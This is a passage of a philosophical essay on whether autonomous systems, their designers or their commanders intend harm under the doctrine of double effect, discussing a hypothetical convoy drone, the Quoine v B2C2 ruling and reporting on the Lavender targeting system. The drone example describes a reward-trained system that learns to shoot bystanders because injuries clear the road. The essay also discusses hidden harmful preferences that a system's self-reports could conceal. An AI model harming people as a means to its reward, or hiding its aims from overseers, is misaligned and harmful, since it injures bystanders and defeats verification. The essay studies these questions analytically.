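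For the convoy drone, let π be firing, with an expected reward of 0.8, and π′ be holding fire, with an expected reward of 0.6. Let Y be the injuries, and suppose that something else hurts the same people at the same moment while the drone holds fire. The rest of the crowd still runs and the road clears, so the convoy has a 0.9 chance of arriving. There is no penalty for firing, so holding fire now has an expected reward of 0.9. Since 0.8 is less than 0.9, the inequality holds. If we fix nothing, holding fire has an expected reward of only 0.6 and the inequality fails, so Y contains nothing superfluous. By this definition, the drone intended the injuries.

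The result is different if the drone fires at gunmen and fragments hit people at the market. Suppose the expected rewards are again 0.8 for firing and 0.6 for holding fire. If something else hurt the people at the market, the gunmen would still be attacking the trucks, and holding fire would still be worth only 0.6, so the drone did not intend these injuries. The definition distinguishes the two incidents just as double effect distinguishes the terror bomber from the tactical bomber.

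Kamm's Counterfactual Test gives the same answers, but we apply it by imagining that the harm will not happen. To apply the definition from Ward and colleagues, we instead imagine that the harm will happen anyway and consider whether the agent still needs to act.

Their refinement about luck makes the definition less suitable for double effect than the simpler version. Their example is a spy who signals to submarines to lead them into minefields. If a submarine misses the signal and wanders into the mines by chance, the spy has not intentionally caused this. So their final definition applies to outcomes in particular circumstances, and it leaves out any circumstances that are not needed to make the alternative as good. Imagine 100 trips past the market. On 60 the convoy would arrive even if the crowd stayed, on 30 it arrives only if the road clears, and on 10 it does not arrive at all. The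 drone cannot tell which trip it is on, so it always fires. On the 60 trips and the 10, injuries that happened without the drone firing would not increase its reward, so the final definition counts it as intentionally causing the injuries only on the other 30. Similarly, under this definition a terror bomber would not intentionally cause the children's deaths if the enemy was about to surrender anyway. But he chose to kill them without knowing that, and double effect assesses the plan he acted on.

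### Comparing the definition with Bratman's marks

We cannot tell from the expected rewards whether the drone is responding to what injuries do or merely has a habit. Training might have left it with a fixed tendency to fire at roadside crowds because the resulting injuries cleared the road and so earned it more reward. In the second version of Ward and colleagues' definition, an observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. Engineers could run the drone in a simulator where somebody else hurts people at the market. If the drone then holds its fire, it was firing for the sake of the injuries, but if it fires anyway, it may only have the habit.

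This resembles Bratman's observation that an intention guides effort. A drone that intended to hurt people would shoot again if its first shots missed, and stop once it had hurt enough of them. Bratman's other marks of intention are harder to find in a drone. A drone that searches through possible actions and predicts their results does something like working out how to hurt people, but one that only reacts to its camera does not. An intention also rules out conflicting plans. A drone that planned ahead would avoid any manoeuvre that sent the people nearest the road behind cover before it fired, but one that chose its actions afresh every second would have no plan for the manoeuvre to conflict with. Ward and colleagues treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision and leave the case of several decisions to future work, so their definition does not distinguish between these drones.

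The behavioural version also applies to very simple devices. A thermostat switches off the heating if sunshine warms the room, so it seems to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. They prove that the two versions agree if a system always maximises its expected utility, however its environment changes, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so, but few real systems meet both conditions.

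They found an example of this difficulty when they tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once he said he already knew. But perhaps GPT-4 had not recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user mentioned it, or perhaps the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An observer who changes one thing in a model's situation can easily change another. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Ward's co-author Tom Everitt and others, measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, which is another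 reason not to infer intentions directly from their behaviour.

What the drone intended also depends on how it represented the market. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The drone may have learned to distinguish obstacles that scatter when it fires from those that don't, without representing anyone as a person or anything as an injury. If so, it intended to scatter an obstacle. Similarly, a soldier who shot at what he took to be scarecrows would not have intended to hurt anyone, even if he should have looked more carefully.

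The definition does not require consciousness, freedom or any understanding of why hurting people is bad. Ward and colleagues say that they are defining only the intention with which an agent acts, not intentional mental states in general. Double effect concerns that same kind of intention, so their definition is useful even to someone who shares Johnson's doubts. It can show that a machine used a harm as a means to its goal, provided the machine represents the harm and adjusts its behaviour to it. A sceptic can refuse to call this an intention and still agree that the definition distinguishes the market shooting from the accident with the fragments.

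### Whether a duty applies to the machine

Even if the drone did intend the injuries in this functional sense, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves would deny that it did wrong. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), they argue that moral constraints do not apply to robots because robots are not agents. A constraint forbids an act even when it would lead to a better outcome, as with a rule against killing one person as a means of saving two. They conclude that robots should bring about the best outcomes they can, even if people should not always do so. They add that it is sometimes wrong for people to create such robots.

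On this view, we couldn't object that the drone used people as a means, only that the outcome was worse than it might have been. We couldn't judge that from the drone's rewards, because it loses 0.1 for firing whether it hurts nobody or a dozen people. Quinn objects to presuming that a victim is available for one's purposes, which gives the argument some support, since a drone presumes no such thing. But the engineers and the commander do have duties, so we would still have to ask about their intentions.

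Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They reject the thesis that we ought to program autonomous systems to do whatever a human ought to do in the same circumstances. One of their reasons is that people can know in advance how a machine will behave, which may affect what they do. For example, an enemy who knows that a drone will attack a target even when there are hostages beside it has less reason to take hostages. A human pilot who arrives to find hostages already there cannot prevent their capture by attacking. It may therefore be permissible to program the drone to do what would be wrong for the pilot. This argument does not require machines to lack intentions or duties, but it does require others to know about the program, and nobody at the market knew what the drone had learned.

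In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho thinks that moral requirements can apply to robots without minds. Ho says a robot that sees a girl drowning and does nothing is morally faulty, because it does not do what moral reasons require, whether or not it can think about them. But Ho also argues that some reasons are available only to human beings. When a woman falls on the stairs and says she can get up by herself, a stranger may still have a reason to help her up, out of the goodwill that people expect from each other. A robot does not take part in such relationships, so it lacks this reason and should sometimes hold back where a person may help.

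A requirement not to hurt bystanders could apply to the convoy drone in Ho's sense, and so could a requirement not to *intend* to hurt them, if we use the functional definition of intention. The drone would meet the second requirement by never choosing an action that would be of no use to it if the harm happened anyway. We would be judging the drone's behaviour against a standard, much as we judge whether a bridge is safe. This would not show that the drone owed the people at the market anything, since it could not have considered what it owed them. We can therefore accept that a machine may intend harm in a limited sense and still deny that it has the kind of duty double effect describes.

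### Programs that check for double effect

Even if a drone has no duties, people may want it to behave as though it had them. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote a program that applies the doctrine using a formal logic, with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. The program's conditions are close to Mangan's four. One concerns what the agent intends, and another concerns whether a bad effect is a means to a good one. The proportionality condition requires the benefits to exceed the harms by more than a set amount.

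The program was tested on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which will kill that person and stop the trolley. The program approved the switch and rejected the push.

The condition about intention did not contribute to this difference. The program found no bad intention in either case and rejected the push only because the death was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote into the background information that the agent ought to save the two people. A rule of the logic then derives an intention from any obligation that the agent has and believes it has. They did not write in an obligation to kill anyone, so the agent has no recorded intention to harm the man even as it pushes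 him under the trolley. If they programmed the convoy drone the same way, they would write in an obligation to get the convoy through, and the drone would meet the condition about intention however it cleared the road.

The condition about means would have to rule out the harmful action. To apply this condition, the program deletes everything in its description of the situation that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still happens. Switching the trolley still saves the two people if there is no man on the other track, but nothing stops the trolley if there is no man for the agent to push. This test does not depend on anyone's intention, so engineers could use it for a drone that intends nothing.

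But the answer can depend on how the harm is described. This logic cannot handle the probabilities in the market incident, so we will assume that firing is certain to clear the road. If the program records injuries to the few people the drone shoots, deleting those people leaves the rest of the crowd in the way, so the injuries count as a means. If it records an injury to the crowd, deleting the crowd empties the road and the convoy gets through without any shooting. The injury then does not count as a means, and the program may approve the shooting. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test is far from perfect.

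They also recognise that the program needs to know what a system really intends. They imagine two self-driving cars, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the car without this liking complies with double effect. They conclude that nobody can verify a system whose workings are completely hidden, and that asking it what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. The behavioural test from Ward and colleagues might help, since the car that likes killing dogs would presumably swerve towards one on an otherwise empty road.

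Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program in which the modeller lists the intended consequences of each action. They applied it to a smart home that controls the lights and can try to evacuate people, and imagined a fire at night when people could find their way out only if the lights were on. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. The program ruled out evacuation because it does not allow a bad effect to be a means to a good one, and the lights being on was both a bad effect and a means of getting people out.

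The modellers had listed the lights being on as an intended consequence too. Under another of the program's rules, no intended consequence may have a negative value, so by the published definitions the plan fails that rule as well. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on, rather than as a means to the evacuation. With that change, the program would permit the evacuation, although the house, the fire and everyone's purposes would be the same.

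If the convoy drone's engineers used such a program, they would list the convoy's arrival as the intended consequence of firing and would not list any injuries. They did not know that hurting a few people clears the road, so they would also leave that out of the program's causal model. The program would then find neither a bad intention nor a bad means, and would approve the shooting if the expected benefits were large enough. It would be checking the engineers' account of what the drone was for. To check the drone's own reasons, the engineers would have to replace their list with the results of experiments on the drone, such as the one in the simulator. Dennis and Fisher hold that developers or deployers must make sure that such a system reasons ethically, because it is not a full moral agent.

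## Is the designer's intention the one to assess?

Engineers decide what a delegated system will aim for, what it will count against an action and what it will ignore. The convoy drone's engineers subtracted a little reward for firing but nothing for hurting anyone, so firing at the market had the higher expected reward, 0.8 against 0.6. If they had also subtracted 0.3 whenever the drone hurt bystanders, firing would have been worth only 0.5, and training would have steered the drone away from it. The commander and the operator had no say in these numbers.

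Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, observes that people design weapons to inflict harm but don't design butter knives for that, though someone could stab you with one. Designers can also limit what a weapon attacks. Even an autonomous weapon has to keep to the categories of target in its program, such as enemy tanks. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) therefore describes these weapons as executing targeting decisions made by their human programmers. If that is right, the decision to fire at the market was the engineers', and we should assess their intention.

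### Robillard's argument

Robillard, a military ethicist, defends a similar view in *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an essay in the New York Times. He writes that programmers' "intentions are written into the system software". He asks us to imagine a group of people carrying out by hand the exact steps of a weapon's program. He doubts that replacing the machine with this group would make any moral difference, and concludes that autonomous weapons raise the same deep moral issues as conventional warfare.

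*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) presents Robillard's argument as a dilemma, which he spells out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017). Either the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, which can guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility and have rights or interests, or it is not. If it is, it is responsible for what it does, and we may wrong it by switching it off or making it fight for us. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, and could have done otherwise. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard thinks that people who worry about a responsibility gap are imagining something incoherent, a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible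 for them.

This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the harm. People who should have known better may have been careless without having a harmful plan. Robillard admits that a weapon's behaviour may not match the intentions of the individuals who contributed to it, which he attributes to the blind spots in any collective action. His dilemma also overlooks things that choose means without being responsible for them. A cat, for example, is not a moral agent in his sense, but it chooses how to stalk a bird without its owner planning it.

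His thought experiment raises the same difficulty. Suppose a hall full of clerks did the convoy drone's calculations with pencil and paper, each multiplying a few numbers and passing the result along, until someone at the end of the line read out an instruction to fire. The clerks would not know that their sums had anything to do with a crowd, and nobody would have planned to make the crowd run. The case would be like that of the planning office that chose its targets as a terror bomber would, although nobody in it had a terror bomber's plan. Robillard may be right that it makes no moral difference whether people or computer chips carry out the steps, but neither version has to involve an intention to hurt anyone.

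Programmers write instructions into software, so it is also misleading to say that they write their intentions into it. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, illustrates the difference with a couple, Hunter and Dakota. Dakota asks Hunter, a programmer, to pick up a loaf of bread and, if the shop has eggs, to pick up a dozen. Hunter comes home with thirteen loaves because the shop had eggs. Hunter followed the instruction as a computer might, but Dakota did not intend Hunter to buy thirteen loaves. Likewise, a specified objective is good evidence of what its designers wanted, but it can lead to things they never wanted.

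### Quoine v B2C2

The clearest court ruling on whose state of mind counts when a program acts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to place orders there automatically. The software calculated its prices from other people's orders, so it needed a fallback price for when there were too few. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of the software, set that price at 10 Bitcoin for each unit of Ethereum it sold.

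In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's own systems left the exchange with very few orders, so B2C2's software used the fallback price. Because there were so few orders, Quoine's system also calculated that two customers trading with borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for about 3,093 Bitcoin. The market price was around 0.04 Bitcoin per Ethereum, so B2C2 had charged about 250 times as much. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

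Quoine argued that the contracts should not stand because the customers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore law, this defence depends partly on whether the other party knew, or in some circumstances should have known, about the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the two programs made them, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge to consider and at what time.

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared the trading software with a kitchen blender, in a passage quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019). The intention behind what a blender does is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on. But the person who switches on trading software doesn't determine how it trades. Thorley held that the knowledge or intention that mattered was the programmer's when he wrote the relevant part of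 the program, since such programs have "no mind of their own".

Four of the five appeal judges agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They considered the whole period from when he wrote the code up to the trades, because a programmer or someone running the program might discover a mistake later and leave the program on to profit from it.

Critics of the trial judge's ruling had complained that no programmer can know about a mistake nobody has made yet. The majority replied that programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and need only have a type of mistake in mind. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he was not acting to take advantage of one. Boonen had foreseen that the software might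 run short of orders to work from, but he thought a sale at the fallback price unlikely. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test left out how the deal looks in the circumstances, which matters most when people trade in person. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Boonen had more or less answered that question the next morning, when he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades.

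Dhanoa thinks that the courts reached the right result but were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. Dhanoa suggests first asking whether a party who used such software had accepted the risk of what it might do. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, had already complained that contract law had no coherent approach to agreements of this kind. For black-box programs, Scholz proposes comparing what the program did with the intentions its user had outwardly shown. This test centres on the user's intention rather than the programmer's, which was central in *Quoine*.

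### What a ruling about knowledge can show about intention

*Quoine* is a contract case about knowledge. The judges were deciding whether a company could hold others to a bargain, not whether anyone had acted permissibly. Knowledge also cannot distinguish the tactical bomber from the terror bomber.

But the majority also asked why Boonen had written the program to produce that price and whether he was trying to exploit other people's mistakes. Double effect requires questions of this kind, and we can answer them with Kamm's Counterfactual Test. If Boonen had been certain that no mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, he would still have needed to give the software a price to work from. Profiting from mistakes was therefore not his main reason for setting it, though the trial judge allowed that his strategy might not have been wholly defensive.

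The case also shows that we can assess what a programmer had in mind long before the program acted, without supposing that he intended everything it did. In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi rejects the theory that contracting software is merely a tool for communication, because that theory would bind users to the results of any malfunction. Treating every result of a program as intended by its designer would be just as harsh.

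The ruling is less useful for choosing between designers and deployers. Boonen wrote the software and was a director of the company that used it, so the court did not have to choose between a programmer and a user with different intentions. The engineers and the commander of the convoy drone, however, are different people with different information.

The majority also limited their ruling to deterministic programs. They defined such a program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and added that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to new conditions. A deterministic system can still have developed its own responses. Once trained, the convoy drone might respond to identical camera images in the same way every time, but it would have developed its response to crowds during training. The majority worked backwards from what the software did to Boonen's reason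 for programming it that way. No engineer programmed the drone to fire at crowds, so working backwards from the shooting leads only to the engineers' reasons for rewarding arrivals and penalising shots. Thorley expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have minds of their own.

### Types of harm and unknown uses

A designer seldom has a particular victim in mind, but people can intend harm without knowing who the victim will be. Someone who poisons a village well intends to kill villagers, even if he has never met them. Leveringhaus notes that it would be hard to predict which enemy tank an autonomous weapon would attack, or where or when. He also imagines a man, Tam, who programs an autonomous weapon to kill non-combatants, and finds no moral difference between him and Tim, who bombs non-combatants to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The majority in *Quoine*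 likewise thought it enough for a programmer to have a type of mistake in mind.

This reply works only if the harm belongs to the type the designer intended. The convoy drone's engineers intended convoys to arrive, and the shooting was a way of making one arrive, but people who intend an end don't necessarily intend every possible means to it. A mother who tells her son to be home by dark does not intend him to steal a bicycle, even if that is how he gets home in time. Tam, by contrast, is like a mother who tells her son to steal one if necessary, because killing non-combatants is part of what he programs the weapon to do.

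Designers also do not know exactly how others will use what they make, and these engineers had never heard of this road or this convoy. *Robots and respect* describes a view on which autonomous weapons are only the means by which the people who deploy them kill. On that view, a designer seems no more the killer than a gunsmith is. Someone who thinks the designer's intention is the one to assess can reply that these engineers, unlike a gunsmith, shaped how their weapon selects what to fire at. They also knew that armies would use an armed drone around convoys, so it does not matter to their intentions that they could not name this one.

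The designers' ignorance does matter to proportionality. Even if they meet the intention condition, they cannot tell whether the good of a particular mission is worth the harm it will probably do, because they could not know whether a convoy would be carrying vaccines to a hospital or furniture to an officers' club. They can only consider their own act of supplying a drone for many missions. Like the planners of a long bombing campaign, they should compare the good and harm they expect overall. They can also rule out some uses, perhaps by making the gun lock near markets. But someone who knows what a mission is for still has to decide whether it is worth flying.

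### Large teams and absent designers

Boonen wrote almost all of B2C2's software himself, but armed drones have many designers. Suppose one engineer has noticed in a simulator that crowds scatter when the drone fires, and another knows that the drone isn't penalized for hurting people. Anyone who knew both facts might guess what the drone would learn, but neither engineer knows both. Robillard replies that this problem arises in every collective action. In the New York Times essay, he cites the Challenger disaster and the BP oil spill. He would ask what each engineer knew or should have known, and whether they should have talked to each other.

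That is a sensible way to investigate a disaster, and *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also argues that collective responsibility may help to close the responsibility gap. But intentions do not add up the way shares of responsibility might. If ten engineers each overlook something, they may together be responsible for a terrible harm, but their oversights do not amount to a plan to cause it. Since no engineer had such a plan, the firm could have had one only because of something about the firm as a whole.

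A designer may also have died or changed jobs before the system hurts anyone. This seems a serious problem only if an intention has to exist at the moment of the harm. A man who posts a bomb and dies before it arrives has still tried to kill the person who opens it, and double effect assesses what he intended when he posted it. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes, suggest treating a programmer's state of mind as still existing until someone changes the code in a way that conflicts with it. A court may need to do this to connect knowledge with the date of a contract, but in ethics we can say that the designer had the intention when they acted.

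The gap in time matters more when something is discovered after the designer has left. Someone who still runs the system can respond to the discovery, and the majority in *Quoine* were right to consider what such a person knows. A retired engineer who reads about the market in a newspaper may have a duty to warn the army, but she does not come to intend harm to anyone, unlike the commander who reads the report and sends the drone out again because of its better record.

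### The convoy drone's engineers

We cannot tell from the reward in the convoy drone's training what its engineers intended, because engineers with different intentions could have chosen the same numbers. Suppose an engineer left out a penalty for injuries because she knew that frightened crowds clear roads and wanted the drone to use this. She would have intended to hurt people as a means, even if she had never heard of this market. Suppose instead that she expected some injuries from stray shots, but left out the penalty because it made the drone too slow to defend convoys against gunmen. She would have foreseen injuries without intending them, and we would have to ask whether they were proportionate. The actual engineers had no plan that relied on injuries.

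We could tell these engineers apart by asking what they would do if they learned that crowds freeze when someone is shot. The engineer who wanted to clear roads would no longer have a reason to leave out the penalty, but the engineer who was worried about gunmen still would. The discovery would not affect any plan the actual engineers had, though it might make them wonder why they had never considered what the drone would do to a crowd.

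The engineers should have considered it. Leveringhaus argues that people who deploy an autonomous weapon cannot escape responsibility by saying they did not foresee a particular action, because they know such weapons are likely to do unforeseen things. They choose to impose that risk on others, and the choice may be reasonable or reckless. He is thinking mainly of the person who programs a weapon with its mission, whose role is closer to the commander's or operator's than to the engineers'. But the engineers also knew that their drone would try actions nobody had suggested to it. They were reckless if they gave it a gun without checking how it behaved around bystanders.

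Perhaps the engineers suspected what a test near a crowd would reveal and avoided running one. The judges in *Quoine* treated deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. If we do the same here, the engineers foresaw the injuries. Their conduct is then much worse, and they would have to show that the injuries were proportionate. That would be difficult, since a simple penalty could have prevented them. But under double effect, the engineers are still only in the position of a culpable tactical bomber. They would be in the terror bomber's position only if they had left the drone as it was because hurting people helped convoys get through.

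If the engineers had watched a recording of the shooting the next morning, they would probably have reacted much as Boonen did and reported a breakdown, which would be good evidence that they had not planned it. Mance would have used Boonen's reaction as a reason to undo the trades, since the exchange could return the money. The engineers' reaction could not undo the injuries, and it would not show that anyone else had intended them.

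## Is the intention of the commander or operator the one to assess?

The convoy drone's engineers had never heard of the market, but the commander knew which road the convoy would take. He also decided to send the convoy and guard it with an armed drone, and he judged the trip worth whatever danger the drone posed to people along the way. Judging whether the mission was proportionate requires knowing these things, which is a good reason to assess the commander's intention rather than the engineers'.

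International lawyers have a further reason to focus on the people who use a weapon. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon is always the act of its user, even when the weapon fails and hits something the user never meant to hit. The user may be the operator or the commander who decides to use the weapon. She thinks programmers cannot in principle be responsible for war crimes when a system fails, because they usually work in peacetime and a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. But people do not intend everything about their own acts, as the tactical bomber's case illustrates.

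The argument for assessing the operator's intention is that she can refuse to carry out the attack. The Israeli pilots in Zohar's anecdotes did not drop their bombs because they saw people the planners had not known about. An operator can likewise decline to launch a drone, and may be able to recall it until it fires. This power matters little, however, if she has neither the time nor the information to use it.

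### Acting under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, agrees that self-driving cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated kinds of agency, but he thinks they act as partners in human–robot collaborations rather than independently. People initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. Philosophers call this supervised agency. Many ethicists describe automated systems as though they acted alone, and then worry that nobody is responsible for what they do. Nyholm thinks supervised agency leaves much less room for such responsibility gaps.

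A shepherd's dog also acts under supervision. If the dog drives a ewe into a river, we can ask what the shepherd wanted, how well he had trained the dog and whether he tried to whistle it back. His answers may show that he was at fault without showing that he meant to drown the ewe. Like Robillard's argument, Nyholm's account concerns responsibility and does not settle the question of intention.

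"Collaboration" may also be too strong a word. Two people carrying a piano downstairs each know what the other is trying to do and adjust to it. The convoy drone does not understand what the commander wants, so it may be more accurate to say that he uses it as an instrument that selects some of its own movements, though he is answerable for using it under either description.

*The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019), a reply to Nyholm, grants that he may be right that automated cars do not act independently, but objects that it often remains unclear how to divide responsibility among the people involved, even after we have found them. It is often unclear, too, whose intention to assess, since the commander starts the mission, the operator supervises it, and somebody else may have written the rules that both follow.

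### Missions, rules and strikes

The people who plan a military mission, set the rules of engagement and carry out an individual strike can have different intentions. A general may order a mission to defeat an army. A rule of engagement is a standing instruction about whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to others they may risk. A staff officer may write one that permits attacks endangering up to five bystanders because she thinks a stricter limit would lose the war. A pilot may then bomb a particular house because he hates the family inside.

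When soldiers choose the targets, philosophers usually apply double effect to the strike, as they do with the two bombers. When a machine chooses them, the purpose of the mission is the same, because somebody still decided what the force was for. There is also still an intention behind the rule, and it matters more, because people now settle in advance, and in general terms, questions that a pilot would have settled on the spot.

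An individual strike may have no human intention behind it. When the convoy drone fires, no human has any intention about the people it is firing at. If a person has to approve each attack, he does have an intention, but it may be only to attack whoever comes next on a list. Similarly, someone who signs a stack of letters without reading them intends to send them, but not to make the particular promises they contain.

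### The Lavender system

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to find people to attack in Gaza. Lavender processes data and is not itself a weapon. As the campaign group Stop Killer Robots points out, people decide separately whether to strike the targets it recommends. The officers kept that final decision but, by their own account, had little to do with choosing the targets.

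+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. People with high enough ratings became potential targets, and at its peak the list had about 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. B., a senior officer, said he felt he had "zero added value as a human" and reviewed dozens of targets every day, spending about 20 seconds on each and checking only that it was a man.

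The officers also described fixed limits on how many civilians an attack could kill. One said the limit for a junior militant was 20, and another said it was 15. According to B., it dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. In attacks on some senior commanders, the army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. Officers often attacked junior militants at home at night, using a program called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted them when a marked man entered his house.

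The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement published in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that it weighs the expected advantage against the expected harm for every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe such tools as only a very preliminary part of the process.

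The denial is hard to reconcile with a recording, obtained by +972, of a 2023 lecture by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, though he also insisted that people made the final decisions. Differences between what the directives required and what officers did under pressure may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

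The officers' testimony has weaknesses too. Fortune (2024) could not verify it, and some of the accounts are hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army began adopting Lavender's list automatically at about the time that bombing would have ended. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that the error rate of about 10 per cent does not come from an independent audit.

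Later reporting supports the claims about limits better than those about review time. About fourteen months into the war, the New York Times reported that immediately after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military had allowed mid-ranking officers to carry out strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The military told it that the rules had changed but its methods remained lawful, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) had already found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

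The Turkish state broadcaster's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* uses openly partisan language to report another +972 investigation. According to this account, the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, and no senior officer had stood trial.

### What a limit on civilian deaths shows

If the officers' account of the limits is true, whoever set them foresaw that civilians would die. But an attack that killed only the militant would also have complied with a limit of 15 civilian deaths. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak overlooks this in a 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, when he says that the military configured the system to cause at least 1,500 civilian deaths for every 100 targets. A limit of 15 per target would allow at most 1,500.

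B. complained that the limit of five made attacks very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The family was therefore an obstacle to his plan, whereas a terror bomber would have been glad to find them there. The officers said they attacked men at home because the men were easiest to find there. If that was their only reason, they would have been just as willing to attack a man who lived alone, and the relatives' deaths were a side effect.

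The same limit could also serve a worse purpose. Two of the officers spoke of a wish for revenge in the army, although one, D., stressed that nobody had told them revenge was the goal. If the person who set the limit wanted families to die in order to punish or frighten the population, he intended their deaths, whatever his subordinates intended. We can't tell his intention from the number, just as we couldn't tell from the drone's rewards what its engineers wanted. We would need to know whether he would have been disappointed to learn that the families had left.

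TRT Haber also relays an allegation that the prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, told his chief of staff that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. Such an order would be important evidence of the whole campaign's purpose, which examining a single strike might never reveal. But the allegation is third-hand. According to the same account, the military tracked the phones of marked men's children to learn when their fathers were at home. If so, Quinn's version of double effect might condemn strikes in which the children's deaths would be only side effects under Mangan's version. The attackers did not need the children to die, but they would have used them to find their fathers, and the children would have died partly as a result.

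The officers said that the same limit applied to every suspected junior militant, however unimportant, and that nobody weighed individual cases. Mangan's fourth condition, proportionality, requires a sufficiently serious reason for allowing a harm, and a limit set in advance for thousands of people cannot establish that there was one in each case. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped direct the war against Islamic State, said that his forces' limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Miller (2025), a philosopher of autonomous weapons, calls the rule apparently used in Gaza an extremely permissive and crude version of proportionality. The officers also said that they used unguided bombs against junior militants to save more expensive ones. Walzer would require an army to accept some sacrifice to spare civilians, and the price of a guided bomb seems a modest one. The military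 replies that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided and that it takes nearby civilians into account when choosing munitions.

Limits on bystanders' deaths do not cover the men Lavender marked by mistake, because the officers chose those men as targets. An officer who approves an attack on such a man intends to kill him. But if the officer believes the man is a militant, he does not intend to kill a civilian.

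Whoever allowed officers to adopt the list could foresee harm that was only a risk in each strike, as the planners of a long bombing campaign can. On the officers' figures, each name had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so an officer who approves 50 names in a day should expect about five mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Across 37,000 names, the expected number is 3,700. Mistakes were therefore practically certain under the rule as a whole, but they were still not intended, because killing the wrong man did nothing to weaken Hamas.

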